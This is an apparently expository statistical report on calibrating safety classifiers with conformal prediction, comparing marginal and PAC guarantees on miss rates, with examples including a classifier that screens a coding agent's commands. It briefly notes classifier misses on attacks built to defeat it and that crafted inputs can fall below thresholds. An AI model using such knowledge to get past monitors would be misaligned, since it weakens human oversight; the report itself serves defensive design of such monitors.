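# Marginal and calibration-conditional (PAC) conformal guarantees for safety classifiers that screen many inputs

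## A calibrated safety classifier and its two guarantees

A safety classifier is a model that assigns a risk score to each input, or to each action that a robot or an AI agent proposes, and blocks or flags it when the score reaches a threshold. Developers use such classifiers to screen requests to chatbots, to check coding agents' commands before they run, and to warn drivers and pilots. Someone has to choose the threshold, which determines how many dangerous inputs get through.

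Conformal calibration is a statistical method for choosing a classifier's threshold. The developer collects a sample of unsafe examples, keeps them out of training, scores them, and puts the threshold at a chosen rank among their scores. This bounds the share of unsafe inputs that the classifier will miss, under fairly weak assumptions about the data and none about the classifier's inner workings.

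The marginal version of the bound holds on average over the calibration samples the developer might have collected. The calibration-conditional version holds, with a stated confidence, for the one threshold the developer actually installs. The difference hardly matters for a classifier that checks a single input, but it matters a good deal for one that checks a million inputs against the same threshold, because an unlucky calibration sample then affects every check.

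### Misses and false blocks

The miss rate is the share of unsafe inputs that the classifier lets through (its false-negative rate). The false-block rate is the share of safe inputs that it blocks (its false-positive rate). For a given classifier, lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false blocks. A low miss rate alone therefore doesn't show that a classifier is useful. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) point out in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* that a warning system that always sounds the alarm meets any target for misses.

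Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports miss and false-block rates for a classifier that checks commands from the company's coding agent before they run. A fast first stage, instructed to err toward blocking, missed 6.6% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions and blocked 8.5% of 10,000 actions from ordinary traffic. After a slower second stage rechecked everything the first had flagged, the false-block rate fell to 0.4% and the miss rate rose to 17%. This classifier outputs only yes or no, so it has no score threshold to calibrate, but it shows the same trade-off between misses and false blocks.

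The set has just 52 examples because one is added only when the agent attempts something dangerous in a real session and somebody catches and labels it. Unsafe examples are often scarce for this reason, and with few of them the threshold depends heavily on which ones the developer happened to get.

### Why only unsafe examples enter the calibration

If 1% of incoming inputs are unsafe, a classifier that blocks nothing is wrong about only 1% of inputs, but its miss rate is 100%. A bound on the overall error rate would therefore be useless, so the calibration has to use the unsafe class alone. This is class-conditional calibration. Vovk (2012) calls it label-conditional in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* and notes that it lets the user control the analogues of false negatives and false positives separately.

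A guarantee for a single class rests on a smaller sample, because the relevant sample size is the number of examples of that class (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*). If a developer has 10,000 labelled inputs and 99 of them are unsafe, a guarantee for unsafe inputs has n = 99.

Calibrating on safe examples instead of unsafe ones bounds how often a classifier flags safe inputs, but not how often it misses unsafe ones. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) calibrated email filters on 2,000 legitimate messages, aiming to flag at most 1% of legitimate mail. With the language model Claude Sonnet 4 as the scorer, the false-block rate fell from 4.0% under a conventionally tuned threshold to 0.8%, but the share of phishing and spam that got through rose from 6.2% to 12.5%. With GPT-4o, the filter also met its target for legitimate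 mail, but the share of phishing and spam that got through rose from 11.3% to 43.6%.

### The threshold and the running example

The threshold τ is the k-th smallest score among the n unsafe calibration examples. The classifier blocks an input when the input's score is at least τ, so a miss is an unsafe input that scores below τ. A smaller k gives a lower threshold, which means fewer misses but more false blocks.

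The running example has n = 99 unsafe calibration examples and a tolerated miss rate of ε = 5%. For the marginal guarantee, the standard rank is ε(n + 1), rounded down, which here is 0.05 × 100 = 5, so the threshold is the fifth-lowest calibration score. The classifier would miss the four calibration examples that score below the threshold and block the fifth, which scores exactly at it. The rank must be at least one, so at ε = 5% the developer needs at least 19 unsafe examples.

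Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, use this rule for a filter that refuses risky robot actions and hands control to a backup policy. They stress that the bound on misses holds for any classifier, even a poorly trained one. A poor classifier typically refuses more safe actions, and Luo and colleagues found the same in experiments with deliberately worse scores.

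The direction of the scale and the handling of ties both cause confusion. In some systems, a low score means danger. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025), for example, describes a pilot alert that scores a flight state by its distances to the nearest unsafe and nearest safe points on record. The logic is the same, with "above" and "below" swapped. Ties occur when inputs receive the same score. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the emails in *ConformalGuard* only 11 distinct scores, so many inputs can share the threshold value. The classifier blocks every input at the threshold, so ties can only lower the miss rate, but safe inputs with that score are blocked too.

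### Two draws, and what the data must look like

The calibrated classifier has two sources of randomness. The calibration set is drawn once, before deployment, and determines τ. A new input is then drawn for each check.

Once τ is in place, it has a true miss rate, the share of unsafe inputs that this one threshold would let through over an endless supply from the same source. Call it R. If S is the score of a new unsafe input, then

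R = P(S < τ, given the calibration set).

R is a fixed but unknown number for the deployed system. Before the calibration sample is drawn, R is random, because a different sample would give a different threshold. Much of the confusion about conformal guarantees comes from treating R as equal to ε.

Both guarantees also require the calibration examples to resemble the later unsafe inputs, but to different degrees. Data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) when every item comes from the same source and no item carries information about the others. They are exchangeable, a weaker condition, when every ordering of the same items is equally probable.

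A small example from Angelopoulos and colleagues shows that exchangeable items need not be independent. Take two items, each either 0 or 1, where the pairs (0,0) and (1,1) have probability 1/8 each and the pairs (0,1) and (1,0) have probability 3/8 each. Swapping the items leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the pair is exchangeable. Each item is 0 with probability 1/2, but if the first item is 0, the second is 0 with probability only 1/4. If the items were independent, that probability would still be 1/2. Cards drawn from a deck without replacement are a more familiar example.

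The marginal guarantee requires only that each new unsafe input be exchangeable with the calibration examples. Luo and colleagues give an example from driving, in which the calibration snippets come from many different scenes but the snippets in use may all come from one scene. The snippets in use then depend on one another, but each can still be exchangeable with the calibration set on its own. The calibration-conditional guarantee requires a stronger assumption, which in its standard form is that the data are i.i.d.

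### The two guarantees

The marginal guarantee, in words: over the draw of the calibration set and the draw of one new unsafe input, the probability that the classifier misses that input is at most ε. In symbols,

P(S < τ) ≤ ε, which is the same as E[R] ≤ ε.

The E stands for the average over all calibration draws. Mootz and colleagues state that their bound applies to this average, not to each fixed calibration set.

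The calibration-conditional guarantee, in words: with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the threshold has a true miss rate of at most ε. In symbols,

P(R ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here ε is still the tolerated miss rate, and δ is the tolerated probability of drawing a calibration set that yields a threshold with a true miss rate above ε. The running example uses δ = 5%. To meet this stricter condition, the developer sets the threshold at a lower rank than the fifth. The 95% confidence applies to the procedure, which yields a threshold with a true miss rate above 5% in at most one calibration draw in twenty. A threshold already in use either has a true miss rate of 5% or less or it does not, and the developer doesn't know which.

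The second guarantee goes by several names. In 2012, Vovk called it training-conditional validity and defined an "(ε, δ)-valid" predictor. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) uses his term. "Calibration-conditional" comes from *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021). Others write PAC, for "probably approximately correct", a phrase from learning theory. The idea is older than these names. Statisticians since Wilks and Wald have studied tolerance regions, which contain at least a stated share of a population with a stated confidence, such as 80% with 99% confidence. Symbols also vary. Mootz and colleagues write δ for the tolerated miss rate, which is ε in this report.

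"Conditional" in this name refers to the calibration set, not the input. A threshold with a true miss rate of 5% may miss 10% of one kind of attack and none of another, if the two are equally common. Bounding the miss rate for particular kinds of input is a separate and harder problem, which *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) addresses using a similar pair of parameters.

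### Five calibration draws

Suppose five teams deploy the same classifier against the same source of unsafe inputs. Each collects its own 99 unsafe examples and sets the threshold at the fifth-lowest score.

| Team | Threshold | True miss rate | Expected misses per 1,000 unsafe inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.31 | 2% | 20 |
| B | 0.36 | 3% | 30 |
| C | 0.42 | 5% | 50 |
| D | 0.45 | 6% | 60 |
| E | 0.51 | 9% | 90 |

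The five true miss rates average exactly 5%, so a marginal guarantee at 5% allows this group. Team E nevertheless lets through nearly twice the tolerated share, and will continue to do so for as long as it keeps its threshold. It can't detect this from its calibration data, because every team sees four of its 99 examples below the threshold. The spread between teams is realistic. Under the Beta distribution that R follows in this set-up, about one calibration draw in twenty gives a true miss rate of 2% or less, and about one in twenty gives 9% or more.

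Bates and colleagues make the same point about researchers with different data sets. A marginally valid method works on average across them, but may not satisfy any one of them. The calibration-conditional guarantee would require at least 95 in 100 teams to end up at 5% or below, compared with three of the five teams in the table.

In general, neither the marginal guarantee nor the calibration-conditional guarantee implies the other, as Yang, Kuchibhotla and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2022) note in *Doubly Robust Calibration of Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift*. For example, a procedure with a true miss rate of exactly 5% in 95% of calibration draws and 100% in the rest would satisfy the (ε, δ) condition, but its average miss rate would be 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 100% = 9.75%. The condition doesn't limit the miss rate in the remaining 5% of draws, although thresholds set by rank on i.i.d. data stay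 far from this extreme.

Which guarantee a user needs depends on how many unsafe inputs are screened with the same threshold. Luo and colleagues observe that a single driver will rarely face more than one imminent collision, so a bound on the probability of one missed warning is roughly what that driver wants. A company with a large fleet has reason to want a stronger guarantee. They attribute the company's concern to dependence between driving situations, which may cause warnings to fail together. But a shared threshold is enough to justify the concern, because if the whole fleet uses team E's calibration, every car has the 9% miss rate, even if the situations are independent.

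### From a miss rate to a number of misses

The miss rate applies only to unsafe inputs, so the expected number of misses is the miss rate times N, the number of unsafe inputs that arrive. Bista and colleagues describe a security team that receives 50,000 emails a day, 1% of them phishing, so N = 500 a day. The team should expect to miss 25 phishing emails a day at a true miss rate of 5%, 10 at 2%, and 45 at 9%. If the phishing share doubles, these counts double too, even if the classifier and its threshold stay the same. Extra legitimate mail adds no misses, but it does add false blocks. At a false-block rate of 1%, 49,500 legitimate emails a day lead to about 500 false blocks.

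The source of the unsafe inputs matters as much as their number. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that improvements to the company's command classifier cut its miss rate from 12% to 7% on synthetic attacks that outside testers had built to defeat it. The company warns against treating the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic. The same caution applies to R and to both guarantees, which hold for unsafe inputs like those in the calibration set.

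## Theory of the true miss rate of a single threshold

### The rank argument

The marginal guarantee can be proved by counting ranks. Let S be the score of one new unsafe input, and suppose for now that S and the n unsafe calibration scores are all different. If the n + 1 inputs are exchangeable, every ordering of their scores is equally probable, so S has probability 1/(n + 1) of taking each of the n + 1 possible ranks.

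The classifier misses the new input when S lies below τ, the k-th lowest calibration score. This happens exactly when S ranks k-th or lower among all n + 1 scores. There are k such ranks, so

P(S < τ) = k/(n + 1).

In the running example, the 99 calibration scores divide the scale into 100 gaps, and the new score is equally likely to fall into any of them. Five of the gaps lie below the fifth-lowest score, so the probability of a miss is 5/100. The standard rank, ε(n + 1) rounded down, is the largest k for which k/(n + 1) is at most ε. Rounding down can make the rule slightly cautious. With 110 unsafe examples, the rank is still 5, so the probability of a miss is 5/111, or 4.5%.

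This 5% differs from the share of misses in the calibration set, which is 4 in 99, or about 4%. A developer who used the 4% to estimate the miss rate would be a little too optimistic, because the same scores determined the threshold.

The exchangeability argument permutes the calibration scores together with the new score, so the probability it gives is an average over calibration sets. To assess a threshold already in use, we have to hold the calibration set fixed and determine where τ falls in the score distribution.

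### The distribution of the true miss rate

We can replace each score with its percentile, the fraction of all unsafe inputs from the same source that score lower, so a score higher than 30% of them becomes 0.30. If the scores have no ties, the percentile of a randomly drawn unsafe input is uniform, meaning that it is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The replacement preserves order, so the k-th lowest calibration score, τ, becomes the k-th lowest percentile. That percentile is the share of unsafe inputs scoring below τ, which is the true miss rate R. When the n calibration examples are i.i.d., R therefore has the same distribution as the k-th smallest of n independent uniform numbers.

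Its density follows from a count. For the k-th smallest number to fall in a tiny interval around r, one of the n numbers must land in the interval, k − 1 must land below it and n − k above it. Multiplying the probabilities by the number of ways to assign the roles gives

density of R at r = n! / [(k − 1)! (n − k)!] × r^(k−1) × (1 − r)^(n−k).

This is the Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. Its mean is m = k/(n + 1), which matches the rank argument, and its variance is m(1 − m)/(n + 2).

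*Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas, 2026) describes a deployment as a single draw from this distribution. The marginal guarantee controls only the distribution's mean. In the paper's small case, with 30 calibration examples and a tolerated error rate of 10%, about 15% of calibration draws give a true error rate above 15%, and about 4% give one above 20%.

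The formula does not depend on the classifier or the kind of input, so a poor classifier and an excellent one have the same distribution of R if each is calibrated on 99 examples with the threshold set at the fifth-lowest score. To narrow the spread around a given average, the developer needs more unsafe examples.

The rank argument needed only exchangeability, but the Beta distribution was derived for independent draws. For example, suppose that only 100 unsafe inputs exist, and that a developer shuffles them, calibrates on 99 and deploys the classifier on the last one. Over all shuffles, the classifier misses the last input with probability 5%, as the marginal guarantee requires. But the calibration set determines which input remains, so given that set, the probability of a miss is 0 or 1 and does not follow a Beta distribution. Ramos and colleagues report, from work by Marques, that the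 long-run share of misses still follows a Beta distribution if the entire later stream of inputs is exchangeable with the calibration set.

### What ties change

Ties can only lower the miss rate, so k/(n + 1) becomes an upper bound when scores are tied. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the chance that the true miss rate R exceeds any given level is then at most what the Beta distribution gives. In the most extreme case, a classifier that gives every input the same score blocks everything and has a miss rate of zero.

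A standard way to avoid blocking all the tied inputs is to settle ties at random, which makes the average miss rate exactly ε. In the 2024 revision of his paper, Vovk shows that this can destroy the calibration-conditional guarantee. Suppose one random number, fixed for the whole deployment, settles every tie for the constant-score classifier. The system then lets every unsafe input through with probability ε and otherwise blocks them all. The average miss rate is still ε, but at ε = 5% one deployment in twenty has no protection. A developer whose classifier gives only a few distinct scores is therefore better off blocking every input that ties with the threshold and accepting the extra false blocks.

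### The running example in numbers

With n = 99 and k = 5, R follows a Beta distribution with parameters 5 and 95. Its mean is 5% and its standard deviation is about 2.2 percentage points, which is large relative to the 5% target.

How often does the true miss rate exceed the target? Consider the lowest-scoring 5% of all unsafe inputs, the ones that look most harmless to the classifier. A calibration set of 99 contains 4.95 of them on average. If it happens to contain five or more, the fifth-lowest calibration score lies within this group and R is at most 5%. If it contains four or fewer, the threshold lies above the whole group and R exceeds 5%. The number of such inputs in the sample follows a binomial distribution, so in general

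P(R > x) = P(Bin(n, x) ≤ k − 1),

where Bin(n, x) is the number of successes in n independent trials that each succeed with probability x. Vovk uses this identity to connect his results with the older theory of tolerance regions.

For the running example, the chance of four or fewer is about 44%. This is the share of calibration draws in which the installed threshold misses more than the tolerated 5% of unsafe inputs, even though the marginal guarantee holds exactly. The share is below one half because the distribution of the true miss rate has a long upper tail, which puts its median, about 4.7%, below its mean of 5%. The true miss rate exceeds 8% in about 9.5% of draws, and it exceeds 10%, twice the target, in about 2.5%.

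An unlucky calibration set is thus one that contains too few of the unsafe inputs the classifier finds hardest to recognise.

### How the spread shrinks

The standard deviation of R is roughly proportional to 1/√n, so halving it takes about four times as many unsafe examples. In the table, the average miss rate is exactly 5% throughout, and only the size of the calibration set changes.

| Unsafe examples (n) | Rank (k) | Standard deviation of R | Draws with R above 5% | Draws with R above 10% |
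|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 1 | 4.8 points | 38% | 14% |
| 99 | 5 | 2.2 points | 44% | 2.5% |
| 999 | 50 | 0.69 points | 48% | under 0.0001% |
| 9,999 | 500 | 0.22 points | 49% | practically none |

With more data, R very rarely exceeds 5% by a large amount, but the share of draws in which it exceeds 5% at all rises towards one half, because the distribution becomes more symmetrical around its mean. Reaching 95% confidence in a true miss rate of 5% or less therefore requires a lower rank than the standard one, however many examples the developer collects.

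An experiment by Vovk agrees with the row for n = 999. He randomly split a public set of 4,601 emails 100 times, each time calibrating a spam predictor on 999 emails at a 5% error level and testing it on another 1,000. The observed error rate had a standard deviation of 1.00 percentage points across splits. The calibration draw accounts for 0.69 points, according to the Beta distribution, and the finite test set also accounts for 0.69. Because variances add, the combined standard deviation is 0.98 points, with half the variance coming from each source.

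### The (ε, δ) statement that split calibration already carries

Because the distribution of R is known, a threshold at the standard rank already has a calibration-conditional guarantee, but at a miss rate somewhat higher than ε. Vovk set this out in two propositions in 2012.

Proposition 2b is the exact one. Let E be a miss rate above ε. The threshold meets the (E, δ) condition if

P(Bin(n, E) ≤ k − 1) ≤ δ,

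and when the scores have no ties it meets the condition only then. In the running example, with δ = 5%, the smallest E that qualifies is 9.0%. The developer who installs the fifth-lowest score can therefore state, with 95% confidence in the procedure, that the true miss rate is at most 9.0%. The same calculation underlies the choice of a lower rank for a developer who needs the limit to be 5%.

Vovk points out that this is close to an ordinary test on held-out data. Suppose a developer fixes a threshold in advance, tests it on 99 unsafe examples and sees four misses. The exact 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate is again 9.0%. Setting the threshold from the calibration set therefore doesn't loosen the limit, provided that the developer chose the rank beforehand.

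Proposition 2a trades precision for a formula that anyone can evaluate by hand. Write E as ε + γ, where γ is the slack. For R to exceed ε + γ, the calibration set must contain fewer than εn of the lowest-scoring ε + γ of unsafe inputs, when it should contain (ε + γ)n on average. Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average of independent observations strays from its expected value, limits the probability of such a shortfall:

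P(R > ε + γ) ≤ exp(−2nγ²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ gives γ = √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). With n = 99 and δ = 5%, the slack is 12.3 points and the limit on the true miss rate is 17.3%, nearly twice the exact limit. For a slack of 5 points, the formula allows a failure probability of up to 61%, while the exact value is 2.5%. The bound is loose because Hoeffding's inequality must hold for events of any probability, including those near 50%, which vary the most from sample to sample, while misses at a rate of 5% vary much less.

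Vovk calls the formula "somewhat crude", but later work often starts from it. For example, *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* builds its bounds for individual inputs on the Hoeffding form. Using the formula is reasonable in a theoretical argument, but it is a poor way to plan how many unsafe examples to collect. To reduce the slack to one percentage point at δ = 5%, the formula requires about 15,000 examples, when about 1,400 are enough.

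### Duchi's proofs

Duchi (2025), in *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction*, gives two more proofs of the Hoeffding form and then sharpens it. His threshold is the plain sample quantile, without the standard rule's correction from n to n + 1. Both rules pick the fifth-lowest score in the running example, but at some sample sizes his rank is one higher, and the bound still holds.

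One of his proofs is essentially Vovk's count. The other compares the share of calibration scores below each possible threshold with the true share below it. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, the two shares differ by less than γ at every threshold simultaneously, with probability at least 1 − 2exp(−2nγ²). This includes the chosen threshold, so its true miss rate R is within γ of the share of misses in the calibration set. R is therefore at most ε + γ and, if the scores are distinct, at least ε − 1/n − γ.

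Developers may well compare several thresholds on the same calibration set and keep the one with a tolerable number of false blocks. R then no longer follows the Beta distribution for a rank chosen beforehand, but a bound that holds simultaneously at all thresholds still applies. This bound is loose for small samples. With 99 examples and 95% confidence, the developer has to add 13.6 percentage points to the observed miss rate.

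The sharper result replaces Hoeffding's inequality by one of Bernstein's type, which takes account of how rare the misses are. Its slack is at most

8 ln(1/δ)/(3n) + √(2ε(1 − ε) ln(1/δ)/n).

For large n the second term dominates, and its factor ε(1 − ε) makes it small when ε is small. Duchi notes that no method could estimate a miss rate from n examples with an error of smaller order than this term. The table compares upper limits on the true miss rate at 95% confidence, for a threshold at the standard rank for ε = 5%. It uses Duchi's original expression, which is slightly tighter.

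| Bound | n = 99 | n = 999 | n = 9,999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial | 9.0% | 6.2% | 5.4% |
| Bernstein type | 15.7% | 7.1% | 5.6% |
| Hoeffding | 17.3% | 8.9% | 6.2% |

For a single threshold at a rank fixed in advance, there is little reason to use anything but the exact calculation, which any statistics package can do. Duchi's arguments are useful instead for problems with no exact answer, such as thresholds that vary with the input.

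### Methods that also train on the calibration examples

Split calibration keeps the calibration examples out of training. This is a drawback when unsafe examples are rare, because training on the 99 that set the threshold could have improved the classifier. Other methods use every example for both training and calibration. In *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference*, Michael Bian and Rina Foygel Barber examined whether these methods keep a guarantee for the calibration set actually drawn.

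They studied three methods for building prediction intervals for a numerical outcome, where an error means that the interval doesn't contain the outcome. Full conformal prediction adds the new case to the data with each possible outcome in turn, refits the model, and keeps the outcomes that don't make the new case look unusual. The jackknife+ fits n models, each without one of the n examples, and measures how far each model's prediction is from the outcome of the example left out. CV+ leaves out one of K groups of examples, or folds, at a time, so it needs only K models.

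| Method | Bound on the average error rate | Bound on the error rate for the data drawn, with confidence 1 − δ |
|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | ε | ε + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) |
| CV+, K folds of m examples | 2ε + √(2/n) | 2ε + √(2 ln(K/δ)/m) |
| Jackknife+ | 2ε | none without further assumptions |
| Full conformal | ε | none without further assumptions |

(For split conformal, n counts only the held-out examples.)

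CV+ keeps a guarantee, but a weak one. With 10,000 examples in ten folds, ε = 5% and δ = 5%, the upper bound on the error rate is about 20%. With 99 examples in nine folds, the bound exceeds 100%, so it rules nothing out.

Bian and Barber prove strong negative results for full conformal prediction and the jackknife+. When the input features vary continuously, they construct for each method a learning algorithm whose error rate is near 100% on almost a fraction ε of data sets and low on the rest. The average error rate stays at ε, so the marginal guarantee holds, but at ε = 5% nearly one developer in twenty gets a system that almost always fails.

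The construction works like a clock. Each example's features determine how many hours it moves the hand forward, and about a fraction ε of the clock face is shaded. To make a prediction for an example, the algorithm adds up the hours of all the other examples and gives an absurd answer if the hand stops in the shaded part. In full conformal prediction, the other examples for a new case are always the whole training set, so the hand stops at the same place for every new case. If that place is shaded, every new case gets an absurd prediction. But the sum for each training example leaves out that example's own hours, so the stopping places spread around the clock. Only a few training examples get absurd predictions, so the errors the method measures on the training set look normal.

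In split calibration, once the developer has trained the classifier, the held-out scores are independent of one another and come from the same fixed model that will score later inputs. A large sample of them will therefore resemble the population. In full conformal prediction and the jackknife+, each example helps fit the models used to evaluate the others, so the measured errors are not independent and may all be misleading at once.

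Highly variable error rates also occur with algorithms less artificial than the clock. Bian and Barber found them with ordinary linear regression when the number of variables was close to the number of examples and the fitted model became unstable. But in an experiment by Vovk with handwritten digits, a full conformal predictor of the nearest-neighbour type was about as steady as a split one. The standard deviations of their error rates over 100 random splits were 0.96 and 0.95 points. The constants in the theorem are loose, and at ε = 5% its lower limit on the share of ruined data sets rises above zero only beyond about 170,000 examples. A simpler construction for full conformal prediction by Angelopoulos and colleagues brings this down to a few thousand.

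That observation led them to conjecture that stability is what matters. Liang and Barber (2023) proved this in *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods*. They assume that the model's predictions barely change when a moderately large number of training examples are added or replaced, though this number may still be a small part of the training set. Under this assumption, both full conformal prediction and the jackknife+ have an error rate close to the intended one for most data sets.

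The condition is hard to verify, however. Ridge regression satisfies stability conditions by construction, and so does bagging, which averages models fitted to random resamples of the data. Most modern learning algorithms are too complex to analyze for stability, and Liang and Barber cite Kim and Barber's result that, without further assumptions, no test can certify stability from data much better than guessing. For a safety classifier built on a large neural network, holding out the calibration examples remains the only one of these methods with a usable guarantee for the deployed threshold.

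## Theory of choosing a threshold with stated confidence

At the standard rank, the threshold in the running example has a true miss rate above 5% in about 44% of calibration draws. A developer who wants this to happen in at most 5% of draws must set the threshold at a lower rank. The binomial identity used to calculate the 44% can also be used to find that rank.

### The exact rule

By that identity, the true miss rate R exceeds ε when fewer than k of the n calibration examples come from the lowest-scoring share ε of all unsafe inputs. The developer therefore uses the largest rank k for which

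P(Bin(n, ε) ≤ k − 1) ≤ δ.

Any smaller rank would also meet the condition but would block more safe inputs than necessary. If k = 1 fails, no rank works, and the developer has to collect more examples or block everything.

The table shows the first five ranks for the running example, with 99 unsafe examples. The last column gives the miss rate that R stays below with 95% confidence.

| Rank (k) | Calibration examples missed | Average true miss rate | Draws with R above 5% | 95% upper limit on R |
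|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1% | 0.6% | 3.0% |
| 2 | 1 | 2% | 3.9% | 4.7% |
| 3 | 2 | 3% | 12% | 6.2% |
| 4 | 3 | 4% | 26% | 7.6% |
| 5 | 4 | 5% | 44% | 9.0% |

Rank 2 is the highest rank that meets the condition, so the threshold moves from the fifth-lowest score to the second-lowest. The average miss rate falls from 5% to 2%. The chance of a bad draw is 3.9% rather than the allowed 5% because the rank must be a whole number. The rank stays at 2 for samples of 93 to 123 examples and rises to 3 at 124. It depends only on n, ε and δ, so the developer can fix it before scoring any examples.

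Every threshold in the table has both kinds of guarantee. For example, the second-lowest score gives a marginal guarantee at 2% as well as the (5%, 5%) guarantee. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (Hulsman, 2022), a master's dissertation at Oxford, works out the conversion in both directions. For an arbitrary procedure, an (ε, δ) guarantee implies a marginal one only at ε + δ − εδ, which gives the 9.75% in the earlier worst case. For a threshold set by rank, the implied marginal guarantee is k/(n + 1), here 2%. A developer who sets thresholds by rank therefore gets both guarantees and only has to choose how low the rank should be.

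With more examples, the developer can use a rank closer to the standard one and keep the same confidence. The next table again uses ε = 5% and δ = 5%. At the standard rank, the average miss rate is 5% in every row.

| Unsafe examples (n) | Standard rank | Rank for 95% confidence | Average miss rate at that rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 1 | none | – |
| 59 | 3 | 1 | 1.7% |
| 99 | 5 | 2 | 2.0% |
| 199 | 10 | 5 | 2.5% |
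| 999 | 50 | 39 | 3.9% |
| 9,999 | 500 | 464 | 4.6% |

The gap between the average miss rate and the tolerated 5% is the margin against an unlucky draw of calibration examples. In large samples it shrinks slowly, roughly in proportion to 1/√n. Even with 9,999 unsafe examples, which few developers will ever have, the average miss rate is still about 0.4 percentage points below 5%.

### What the lower threshold costs in false blocks

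Moving the threshold from the fifth-lowest calibration score to the second-lowest increases confidence, but it also blocks every safe input that scores between the two. If no safe inputs score there, the move adds no false blocks.

The false-block rate depends on how much the scores of safe and unsafe inputs overlap. Luo and colleagues describe the two extremes. No threshold can tell safe and unsafe inputs apart if their scores have the same distribution, while some threshold has no misses and no false blocks if the distributions don't overlap. Real classifiers fall in between, and even unlimited calibration data would not reduce their false-block rate below the minimum set by the overlap.

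To estimate roughly how many more safe inputs are flagged when the miss rate is lowered, suppose that safe and unsafe scores are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that the distance between their means measures the classifier's quality. The table compares thresholds with true miss rates of exactly 5% and 2%, the average miss rates in the running example.

| Distance between centres | False-block rate at 5% misses | False-block rate at 2% misses |
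|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 85% |
| 2 | 36% | 52% |
| 3 | 8.8% | 17% |
| 4 | 0.9% | 2.6% |

The increase is largest in percentage points for the mediocre classifier in the second row. For the good classifier in the last row, the false-block rate rises by less than two points but nearly triples, which can still mean many blocked inputs because most traffic is safe. Of the 49,500 legitimate emails a day in the earlier phishing example, it would block about 1,280 instead of about 460.

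Even the marginal guarantee can force a high false-block rate when there are very few unsafe examples. Luo and colleagues prove that any rule that uses only the order of the scores and keeps its guarantee for every data distribution has a worst-case false-block rate of at least 1 − (n + 1)ε, where n is the number of unsafe examples. With ε = 5%, this bound is 50% at n = 9 and reaches zero at n = 19, where the standard rank first becomes usable.

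### The fewest unsafe examples

The smallest usable sample is the one that just allows k = 1, where the threshold is the lowest unsafe calibration score. For the marginal guarantee, the probability of a miss, k/(n + 1), is then 1/(n + 1), which is at most ε when

n ≥ 1/ε − 1.

For the (ε, δ) guarantee, the true miss rate exceeds ε only if none of the n examples comes from the lowest-scoring share ε of unsafe inputs. Each example avoids that group with probability 1 − ε, so all of them avoid it with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. Setting this to at most δ and taking logarithms gives

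n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε).

| Tolerated miss rate (ε) | Marginal | (ε, δ), δ = 5% | (ε, δ), δ = 1% | (ε, δ), δ = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 | 90 | 135 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 459 | 688 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 6,905 |

For small ε, ln(1 − ε) is close to −ε, so the second formula is approximately ln(1/δ)/ε. The minimum sample for the (ε, δ) guarantee is therefore larger than the marginal one by a factor of about ln(1/δ), which is 3.0 at δ = 5% and 6.9 at δ = 0.1%. Dividing δ by 50, from 5% to 0.1%, requires only about 2.3 times as many examples, whereas dividing ε by 50 would require about 50 times as many.

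Real data sets often miss even these minimums. Tong, Xia and colleagues (2018), in *Neyman-Pearson classification*, give the example of a much-used lung cancer data set with 181 patients, 31 of whom have mesothelioma. A researcher who wants 95% confidence of missing at most 5% of mesothelioma cases needs 59 cases for calibration alone, almost twice as many as the data set contains. Using all 31 for calibration and setting the threshold at their lowest score gives 80% confidence in a 5% limit, or 95% confidence in a 9.2% limit. The 52 real dangerous actions on which Anthropic tested its command classifier would also be slightly too few to calibrate a scored classifier to this standard, since they would give only 93% confidence in a 5% limit.

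Tong and colleagues avoid the minimum sample size by assuming that the features of each class follow a multivariate bell curve, with the same spread in every class. The scores then follow bell curves too, so the researcher can estimate the cutoff for the lowest 5% from the sample's centre and spread, even if no example has scored that low. The method relies heavily on this assumption. The threshold depends on the lower tail of the unsafe scores, and a sample of 31 gives almost no evidence of whether that tail has the assumed shape. An attacker who designs inputs to look harmless will also add scores to that tail.

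At the minimum sample size, the lowest-scoring unsafe example sets the threshold. If that example is a harmless input mislabelled as unsafe, and its score is very low, the classifier will block most safe traffic. The miss rate is still under control, but the product may be unusable. This is a practical reason to collect enough examples for a rank of at least 2 or 3, which takes 93 or 124 examples at ε = δ = 5%.

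### Tolerance regions since 1941

The rule dates back to 1941, when the statistician Samuel Wilks asked in *Determination of sample sizes for setting tolerance limits* how large a sample must be for its smallest and largest values to enclose a stated share of the population with a stated probability. His central result, as Hulsman recounts it, was that the share of a continuous population lying between two ranked sample values has a distribution that depends only on the ranks, whatever the population's shape. *Wilks tolerance limit sample sizes* presents a later method for solving Wilks's sample-size equation.

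In Wilks's original problem, the region runs from the smallest sample value to the largest, so it leaves out part of the population at each end. By the symmetry of the ranks, the combined share left out has the same distribution as the share below the second-smallest value. For 95% of the population with 95% confidence, Wilks's equation therefore gives a sample size of 93, which is also the smallest at which the classifier's threshold can move up to rank 2. A region open at one end needs only 59, a number also familiar from nuclear licensing.

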